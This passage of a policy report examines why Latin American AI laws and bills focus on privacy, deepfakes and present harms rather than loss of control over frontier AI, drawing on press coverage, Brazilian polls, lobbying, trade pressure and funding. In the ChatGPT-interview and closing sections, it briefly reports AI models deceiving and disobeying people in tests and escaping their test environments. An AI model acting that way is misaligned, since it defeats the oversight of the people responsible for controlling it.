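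Even in these cases, the omission of loss of control shows only that the drafters gave it low priority. They may have thought the risk was real but someone else's responsibility, or that a general duty of safety would cover it. Calling the omission neglect also assumes that a Brazilian or Chilean rule could have reduced the risk.

### How newspapers covered a researcher's warning

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not have a plan yet. The story reached readers in Brazil, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay within about a day.

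Eight articles from five countries give a rough idea of how much of the coverage was local. One is clearly a translation: McMahon (2026), in *Por que há o temor sobre IA acabar com a humanidade*, wrote for the BBC, and the Brazilian daily Correio Braziliense republished the Portuguese version. In Uruguay's El País, Zeballos Báez (2026), in *Trabajó en OpenAI y Anthropic y renunció con una feroz advertencia*, has the byline, but the page is tagged EFE, the name of Spain's news agency. EFE's story also ran in Spain, as Público's *Dimite un ingeniero de Anthropic y OpenAI* (2026). The origin of two Costa Rican articles is unclear: La Nación's *Dimite un investigador de Anthropic que acusa a la empresa* and, from a business newspaper, El Financiero's *¿Por qué Jacob Coxon renunció a Anthropic?*

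The other four have local bylines: Erlich in the Brazilian magazine VEJA; Pinho in Correio Braziliense; Gutierrez (2026), in *Tres investigadores de Anthropic renuncian; alertan que la IA podría matarnos*, for the Mexican site SDPnoticias; and Roca Canales (2026), in *¿Frenar la IA antes de que sea tarde?*, for Peru's El Comercio. So at least one and perhaps four of the eight articles consisted mainly of foreign copy. But a local byline doesn't guarantee local reporting, since a journalist in Lima or Mexico City could have written the story from Coxon's post and agency reports. The eight articles are also not a random sample, so the share of agency copy across the region could be quite different.

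Four of the eight articles ran under technology, three under world news, and VEJA's under economics. None ran under politics. Editors apparently saw the resignation as an event at a foreign company. Roca Canales came closest to treating it as a policy question, with a headline about whether to slow AI down before it is too late. The article also mentioned that another Anthropic specialist had resigned with a warning some months earlier.

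Some headlines overstated Coxon's claim. He was describing what AI developers believe, and Zeballos Báez's headline made that clear, but Público quoted him as predicting that AI could kill everyone. According to Gutierrez's headline, three Anthropic researchers had resigned, but the article's summary names only Coxon. The number may come from two colleagues who publicly shared his concern, Hubinger and Samuel Marks. Hubinger, at least, had not left, since the BBC still described him as an Anthropic scientist a week later.

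### The interview with ChatGPT

Correio Braziliense published two explanations of the affair on 15 September, one of them from the BBC. The other was Pinho's (2026) interview with ChatGPT, *Esperar uma prova de perigo é imprudente* ("Waiting for proof of danger is imprudent"). The headline is in quotation marks and apparently comes from one of the chatbot's answers.

ChatGPT gave a sensible answer when asked whether Coxon was right. It said he had described a real concern but generalised too much, because AI developers do not all think alike. Hubinger had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. In a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something equally serious. Between 38% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording.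 ChatGPT added that these figures are opinions, not probabilities calculated from past events, since no superintelligence has ever existed.

But ChatGPT is a product of OpenAI, one of the two companies Coxon had accused, so it was an odd choice of independent expert. Readers also couldn't learn from the interview what anyone in Brazil thought. A journalist in Brasília could have called AI Safety Brazil, or the team in nearby Goiás that had tested the safeguards of 14 models.

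According to the article's subheading, there is no evidence that any AI has escaped human control, though advanced systems have deceived and disobeyed people in controlled tests. This may be true in the strict sense. But Pinho's introduction does not mention that Anthropic's models had left their test environment that summer, so a reader could easily conclude that all the bad behaviour was confined to the laboratory.

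The translated article was arguably more useful, because it reported people's disagreements. McMahon noted that Hubinger considered the risk from current systems low. The article also cited critics who say that companies exaggerate AI's abilities for publicity or profit, and others who suspect that regulation would protect the market leaders from competitors. Foreign articles are therefore not necessarily worse for readers, but readers do not learn from them what Brazil could do.

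It is hard to say how widely the region's press covered the summer's incidents themselves, or whether any Latin American government or legislature formally responded to them or to Coxon. In the following months, politicians in Chile and at the Ibero-American meeting in Madrid discussed AI proposals that were mainly about other issues.

### What pollsters ask people to fear

The most detailed figures on public fears come from Brazil. Datafolha's *Consumo e uso da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2025) surveyed 2,798 people aged 16 and over in July 2025. Respondents could choose several fears about AI from a list. The table gives the percentage who chose each of eight fears, including the four most common.

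| Fear | All | Primary education | Higher education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled collection and use of personal data | 42 | 28 | 53 |
| Malicious use, manipulation or surveillance | 36 | 19 | 58 |
| Mass unemployment | 34 | 25 | 36 |
| Convincing disinformation on a large scale | 31 | 17 | 51 |
| Lack of adequate laws on AI | 25 | 13 | 43 |
| Repeating or increasing prejudice | 20 | 17 | 24 |
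| Difficulty understanding how AI produces its results | 17 | 18 | 14 |
| A faster climate crisis | 12 | 13 | 14 |

The survey's list of fears had no option for AI escaping human control, so it cannot show how many Brazilians fear this. The most common fear contains the words "without control", but it refers to what others do with people's data. The closest option is the difficulty of understanding how AI produces its results, which is a problem for anyone supervising a system but applies equally to software that assesses loan applications.

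Only 6% of respondents said they had no fears. People with higher education were much more likely to fear malicious use, disinformation and weak laws, but slightly less likely to fear opaque systems. Prejudice was among the less common fears, chosen by 20% of white Brazilians and the same share of Black and brown Brazilians. This suggests that the harm Brazilian scholars stress most is not the one Brazilians think of first, even among those most exposed to it. It does not mean that algorithmic racism is rare.

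Datafolha also asked an open question, which avoids the problem of missing options. It asked 2,060 people with some understanding of AI to explain in their own words what AI is. Only 4% said something negative, such as that it creates fake videos, photos and news, while 6% mentioned its possible effects, such as replacing workers. None of the categories Datafolha reports is about machines that people cannot control. However, Datafolha asked for a definition, so someone who was afraid of AI had little reason to say so.

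Answers about jobs depended heavily on the wording of the question. About a third of respondents chose mass unemployment from the list of fears, but 49% said AI threatened their own job or profession. The 49% includes everyone who answered 3 or more on a scale from 1 to 5, so it counts people who saw only a moderate threat. A survey that asked about losing control of AI would face the same difficulty.

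More recently, Febraban (2026), the Brazilian banks' federation, surveyed 3,000 adults in June. The report's introduction mentions public concerns about privacy, disinformation, deepfakes, biased algorithms, jobs and the limits of regulation, but not loss of control. Among respondents who had never used AI tools, 27% said their main reason was fear of making a mistake or receiving false information, 18% cited privacy, and just 5% said they did not trust the technology. These answers explain why people avoid chatbots but don't show how they see AI's future, since someone can use ChatGPT every day and still worry about where AI is heading.

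*Usos da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* describes an online poll that DataSenado, the Brazilian Senate's research institute, ran in September 2025. The poll asked how people use AI and how the law should punish crimes committed with its help. It drew 679 responses, probably from a self-selected group, so they may not represent Brazilians in general. Its questions still show that the Senate was interested in criminal misuse of AI.

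International surveys give different impressions of how worried the region is. The Stanford figures that Gomez Pineda cites suggest optimism about AI products. But according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in the spring of 2025 found Brazilians among the people most concerned about AI's growing presence in daily life. Both findings can be true, since a person can expect AI to be useful on balance and still feel more worried than excited. Neither question shows whether people are worried about losing jobs, fake videos or AI systems that nobody can switch off.

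It is unclear whether any survey from 2025 or 2026 covering Mexico, Argentina, Chile or Colombia compares fear of losing control of AI with fear of losing jobs or being deceived.

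## What explains the balance between the two concerns?

Latin American legislators probably concentrate on present harms because those harms are visible, and because the experts they consult have long worked on privacy, consumer and internet law. Few people with comparable standing have asked them for rules on loss of control over AI. Copying from Europe explains the risk tiers in their bills better than it explains the lack of such rules. Company lobbying weakened Brazil's AI bill, but in the documented cases companies opposed provisions on other subjects. Some of these explanations predict the same laws, so the evidence cannot fully distinguish between them.

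### Copying from Europe

If Latin American drafters simply copied what Europe had, their early bills should lack rules on general-purpose models, as the European Commission's 2021 proposal did. Bills written after December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on such rules, should contain them.

| Text | Date | EU rules on general-purpose models at the time | What the drafters included |
|---|---|---|---|
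| Chile, motion | 2023 | Under negotiation | Nothing |
| Chile, government bill | May 2024 | Agreed, and approved by the European Parliament | Nothing |
| Brazil, Senate text | November 2024 | In the Act | Duties for general-purpose models, with a different meaning of systemic risk |
| Colombia, bill 043 | 2025 | In the Act | Nothing specific to the most capable models |
| Peru, regulation | 2025 | In the Act | Nothing |
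| Argentina, Brügge bill | July 2026 | In the Act | The EU's duties for ordinary general-purpose models, but not its tier for the most capable |

Timing clearly explains only Chile's 2023 motion. President Boric's 2024 bill may have been copied slowly, since officials can take months to draft a bill and his message to deputies described the EU Act only by its four risk tiers. Delay cannot explain the later texts. Senator Gomes used the EU's term "systemic risk" but changed its meaning, and Brügge kept the lighter duties but left out the stricter ones. Both copied selectively, so something else must explain what they chose.

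Latinoamérica21's June 2023 opinion article *Artificial Intelligence* shows how the delay could arise. Its subtitle came from an open letter in which AI researchers and others called for a six-month pause and asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The article doubted that the pause would be enough. It then recommended the EU's risk tiers as a starting point for the region, although they were designed for risks other than loss of control. It linked to the 2021 proposal, even though the European Parliament had approved a version with rules for general-purpose models eight days earlier.

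The wording of the bills also partly supports copying as an explanation. In *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism*, Smart (2025) mapped 77 AI laws and bills in 11 countries up to January 2025 and examined those of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru closely. Many repeat language from the EU, UNESCO and the OECD without adapting it to local institutions. Smart did not code the texts for rules on general-purpose models, and read each bill as introduced, so most later changes are missing.

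But legislators in all four countries also proposed or passed criminal laws against sexual deepfakes and other abuse of women and children that uses AI. In April 2025 Brazil introduced longer sentences for psychological violence against women when the offender uses AI. Smart's view that richer countries largely lack this focus on gender-based violence seems overstated, because the EU criminalised the sharing of sexual deepfakes in 2024 and the United States followed in 2025. Still, the Latin American laws do not come from the EU's AI Act. Legislators in the region evidently write rules outside the European template when a harm seems concrete enough.

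### The lawyers behind the bills

Politicians who know little about AI are likely to turn to people who have already helped them regulate technology. In Brazil, these people mostly come from privacy and internet law. The commission of jurists that drafted the original text of Bill 2338 included Laura Schertel Mendes, Danilo Doneda and Bruno Bioni, leading scholars of data protection, and Miriam Wimmer, a director of the data protection authority.

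The same circle took part in the next stage. According to the minutes from Senado Federal, speakers at one hearing of the Senate's AI committee included Patrícia Peck, who heads an institute for digital ethics, a representative of a research institute on internet and society, and Estela Aranha, the Justice Ministry's special adviser on digital rights, who had also sat on the commission of jurists. In *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica*, Kalil traces how the participants fought over the meaning of risk, rights and participation in successive versions of the bill. Most of them still shared a legal vocabulary in which a risk is a threat to somebody's rights.

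Two newer Brazilian bills also extend existing branches of law to AI. In June 2026 the Chamber of Deputies' science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of consumers who use AI, including human review of automated decisions, deletion of their data, and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The same committee approved a bill to amend Brazil's internet law so that data-protection rules cover the data AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026).

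This background may even explain the one marker that several of the region's bills meet, a duty to report serious incidents. Brazil's data protection law already makes companies report data breaches, so a privacy lawyer would find such a duty natural. But the EU's 2021 draft AI Act contained one too, so the duty could have come from there.

The evidence is thinner outside Brazil. Brügge thanked specialists in privacy and digital rights, and Boric's government chose the data protection agency to enforce its bill. It is also unclear whether the experts shaped the priorities, since a senator who already worries about facial recognition will naturally invite people who study surveillance.

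### Do countries without frontier developers have a reason to act?

A country that hosts no frontier developer may see little point in rules for one. According to figures that Smart cites, 109 foundation models (large general-purpose models) came from the United States in 2023, 20 from China, and far fewer from anywhere else. If the lack of frontier developers explains Latin America's priorities, we would expect other countries without them not to build safety capacity either, and Latin American legislatures to avoid other rules that mainly bind foreign technology companies.

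Singapore contradicts the first prediction. It has no frontier developer, but in 2024 it made a university research centre its AI safety institute and helped found the international network of such institutes. It had set up the centre in 2022 with about S$50 million (roughly US$36 million), nearly twice what Brazil's national AI plan assigns to regulation and governance, although Brazil's economy is about four times as large. President Kast's government in Chile admires Singapore for encouraging investment, and Singapore has evidently done that while also paying people to test models.

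Singapore is much richer per person than any Latin American country and is a regional centre for technology companies. Kenya is a better comparison on income. It joined the network in 2024 and took part in its multilingual tests, which included Swahili. Kenya's contribution is small, but it shows that a government can take part in safety work without power over the companies.

Brazil contradicts the second prediction. Its AI bill would make developers pay for Brazilian content they use to train models, and nearly all the largest developers are foreign. Its government has also proposed special competition rules for the biggest digital platforms. Companies also take Brazilian law seriously. Andressa Michelotti, a researcher at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, told Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) that companies fought a Brazilian bill on online platforms because it could set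 a precedent for other developing countries.

Lack of leverage is a more convincing explanation for small countries than for large ones. A developer would lose little by leaving Honduras but would be reluctant to give up Brazil, which has more than 210 million consumers. Small countries could bargain together, but Ebner and colleagues don't expect them to agree quickly, partly because of political uncertainty and dependence on foreign technology companies.

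### AI as a chance to develop

Many politicians in the region see advanced AI mainly as something their countries lack. In August 2026 the rapporteur of Brazil's AI bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, told PB Agora that Brazil "cannot miss this opportunity" to take a leading role in the new digital economy. A government that thinks this way is likely to spend on models, computing and skills before it spends on controlling AI.

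LatamGPT, the open model from Chile's CENIA, fits that prediction. Its training texts are in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages, and it is meant to represent Latin America better than foreign models do. The regional development bank CAF and Amazon's cloud company have supported it, and the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile also provides computing. Even a project meant to strengthen sovereignty therefore relies partly on an American supplier.

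LatamGPT's developers do not appear to have published results from systematic tests for dangerous capabilities or from organised attempts to break the model's safeguards. This matters little for loss of control, because LatamGPT is far less capable than frontier models. It matters more for misuse, because the MiJaBench tests showed that even much smaller models can produce hate speech.

Data-centre policy follows similar priorities. Brazil's Congress has considered incentives to attract data centres, and a 2024 bill would also require them to undergo energy audits, report emissions and manage their waste. Their energy use, emissions and waste burden the people who live nearby. None of the measures covers what companies do with the computing power, although a government could ask who is training models at a large data centre in its country.

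Countries can pursue development and safety together, and the desire for development may influence what kind of safety institute the region builds more than whether it builds one. ITS Rio and the think tank CEBRI have proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" for Brazil, which would advise government and test systems without regulating companies. The institute that Brazil announced in Paris in 2025 was reportedly going to focus on environmental uses of AI.

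### Lobbying in Brasília

The technology industry lobbies intensively in Brazil. Agência Pública reported that the news site Núcleo searched LinkedIn and found 75 people working on government relations for 15 large technology companies. Two thirds of these people had previously worked in government. Meta had at least 19 and Google 13, counting YouTube. The true number is probably higher, because some lobbyists don't describe their jobs on LinkedIn and the count leaves out industry associations.

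The best-documented campaign was against Bill 2630, which would have given online platforms new responsibilities for content. Google published a post against it on its homepage and hired Brazil's former president Michel Temer to represent it in Brasília. An unnamed participant in the negotiations described a "very clear quid pro quo" involving the construction of data centres. In 2024 the president of the Chamber declared the bill dead.

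Lobbyists also changed the AI bill. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta resisted it, according to a December 2024 report by the news site Brasil de Fato. In an opinion article for the same site, researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins listed what opponents won in the previous month's negotiations. Besides cutting the protections for workers, Gomes let more projects follow simplified rules. But opponents failed to stop regulators from adding to the list of high-risk uses. Valente and Martins support regulation and belong to a group that campaigns on communication rights, but their account of the cuts agrees with Data Privacy Brasil's.

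Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) still backed the weakened text, but called the pressure from powerful industries extremely worrying. Gomes then removed more passages to get the bill through committee on 5 December. Brasil de Fato reported that the main dispute at that point was whether AI systems should have to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation.

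None of these accounts mentions a duty to test frontier models, and Gomes's text of 28 November did not contain one. Lobbying explains why the bill became weaker on jobs and disinformation, but there is no direct evidence that it kept out rules on loss of control. Senators might have left such rules out because they expected resistance, but the record would not show this.

The influence of lobbying is also hard to separate from the wish for development. Valente and Martins say the federal government began to favour a weaker bill when its economic and industry ministries joined the negotiations, possibly at the urging of business. Those ministries might have wanted lighter rules even without lobbying.

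### American trade pressure

The United States has put heavy trade pressure on Brazil, but the published complaints about AI concern other parts of the bill. In October 2025 the National Foreign Trade Council, an American business group, asked the US government to treat Bill 2338 as a trade barrier (NFTC, 2025). It objected mainly to paying for training data, which it compared to a tax on foreign developers. It also complained that the bill covers low-risk uses, fails to distinguish developers from the companies that deploy their systems, and gives the data protection authority too much power. It wanted rules limited to high-risk uses, which would move the bill further from rules based on a model's capabilities.

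On 15 July 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative imposed a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. Its reasons included digital trade, electronic payments, ethanol, intellectual property and illegal deforestation, but its announcement does not mention the AI bill (USTR, 2026). According to The Rio Times (2026), the main targets of the US government's March 2026 trade-barriers report were Brazil's public payment system Pix, a proposed digital competition law, taxes on small parcels and social media rules.

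This trade case cannot have caused the Senate's choices, because Washington opened its investigation in July 2025, seven months after the Senate passed the bill. The case could have influenced the Chamber, which postponed its vote again in the month of the tariff. However, the Chamber had already postponed the vote in June for domestic reasons, according to Correio do Povo.

Trade pressure could matter more if Brazil tried to regulate frontier models. Rules that applied above a computing-power threshold would at first cover mostly American and Chinese companies. The NFTC already objects to Brazil's proposed competition rules partly because they would mainly affect American companies, and it could make the same complaint about rules based on a threshold.

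### Who pays for the experts?

Safety groups in Latin America have depended on a few foreign donors, above all Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. Among the safety programmes in the table below, Condor Camp, which is for Brazilian students, received the most in total. Open Philanthropy lists $301,197 for it in June 2023, and the funder's *Condor Camp* lists more than twice as much a year later.

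Digital-rights groups also rely on American foundations, but they started earlier. In 2015, three years before Brazil passed its data protection law, the Ford Foundation gave the Brazilian research centre InternetLab $172,000 to study how the government and companies handled personal data and to recommend policies (*For research on current practices of data collection, storage and use*). Derechos Digitales, a Chilean group that works across the region, has a second American funder, the Mott Foundation (*General Purposes*).

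| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety and catastrophic risk** | | | |
| Condor Camp | Student programme, 2023 | $301,197 | Open Philanthropy |
| Condor Camp | Student programme, 2024 | $652,465 | Open Philanthropy |
| Programme at ITAM, Mexico | Research on catastrophic AI risks | $390,155 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carreras con Impacto | Mentoring and courses in Spanish | $189,000 | Open Philanthropy |
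| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | AI policy in the EU and Latin America | $110,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| **Digital rights** | | | |
| InternetLab | General support, 2024–2028 | $800,000 | Ford Foundation |
| Data Privacy Brasil | General support, 2022–2025 | $353,000 | Ford Foundation |
| Data Privacy Brasil | General and project support, 2025–2026 | $255,000 | Ford Foundation |
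| Derechos Digitales | Labour and digital rights, 2023–2026 | $275,000 | Ford Foundation |
| Derechos Digitales | Rapid response fund, 2025–2026 | $350,000 | Ford Foundation |
| Derechos Digitales | General support, 2026–2027 | $200,000 | Mott Foundation |

The safety grants add up to $1.64 million and the digital-rights grants to $2.23 million. Neither list is complete, so the totals do not show which field has more money. But they suggest that a shortage of money does not fully explain the balance, because $1.64 million is a substantial sum for a field as small as safety.

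Well over half of the safety money in the table went to student camps. Only $110,000, less than 7%, was specifically for AI policy, and that grant also covered Europe. Most of the digital-rights grants instead supported permanent organisations for a year or more, with staff who could comment on bills. When the US government investigated Brazil's trade practices, for example, Data Privacy Brasil Research could respond in a joint comment with Public Citizen, an American organisation.

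Safety groups are fragile because they depend on so few donors. Condor Camp and the ITAM programme have both closed. Outreach in the region also lost money when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Its founder had been a major donor to work on catastrophic risks.

Some Brazilians in the field also think foreign money damages its legitimacy, because local institutions do not want to look like branches of someone else's project. But foreign money alone can't be the problem, since Brazil's Congress listens to groups that the Ford Foundation supports. A more likely explanation is that digital-rights groups have worked on Brazilian laws for a decade, while safety groups are new and their donors belong to a movement that many local scholars distrust.

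### Harms that people can see

Legislators may also concentrate on present harms because those harms have victims who can come to them. Smart found that a Peruvian bill against AI-generated child abuse material cited specific incidents to justify its urgency. Four of the eight Chilean AI bills that Smart counted would change criminal law to address AI-enabled crimes such as fraud, identity theft or sexual abuse. Support for such laws crosses party lines. The public also tends to choose familiar dangers, as in the Datafolha survey, where misuse of personal data came first.

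The EU's example suggests that visible harms are not the whole explanation. Europeans also suffer from biased software and deepfakes, and their legislators dealt with both those harms and the most capable models. Visible harms explain why Latin American lawmakers regulate police cameras, but not why they couldn't also add a short section on frontier models.

Mexico's work on nuclear weapons is another counterexample. No AI system has caused a nuclear launch, but Mexico led a UN resolution to prevent one. Its disarmament diplomats had decades of experience and could fit AI into their existing work. So governments in the region can take a danger seriously before it occurs if they have an institution responsible for it. No institution in Latin America has that responsibility for loss of control over civilian AI.

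Even deepfake laws depended partly on institutions, because legislators could build on laws against gender-based violence that feminist lawyers had spent decades developing. Visible victims and experienced advocates usually appear together, so it is hard to tell which matters more.

### What should have changed after the summer of 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped tests, and the explanations differ on how Latin American governments should react.

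| Explanation | Expected reaction |
|---|---|
| Copying from Europe | New bills add frontier rules as the EU begins to enforce its own |
| Privacy and internet lawyers | Little change until other experts join them |
| Lack of leverage | Little change in national law, more interest in joint action |
| Development and sovereignty | Safety work only where it also promises investment or local capacity |
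| Lobbying and trade pressure | Strong resistance to any rule that singles out frontier developers |
| Funding | Change only if donors or governments pay for permanent policy staff |
| Visible harms | Rapid change, especially if an AI agent damages an organisation in the region |

Five months is a short test, but Chile already provides evidence against the copying explanation. Its government's substitute bill of December 2026 drops the European model and requires no prior authorisation, which development priorities and a wish for investment explain much better. The visibility explanation is still plausible, because none of the hacked organisations was publicly known to be Chilean, so deputies in Santiago had no local victim to hear from.
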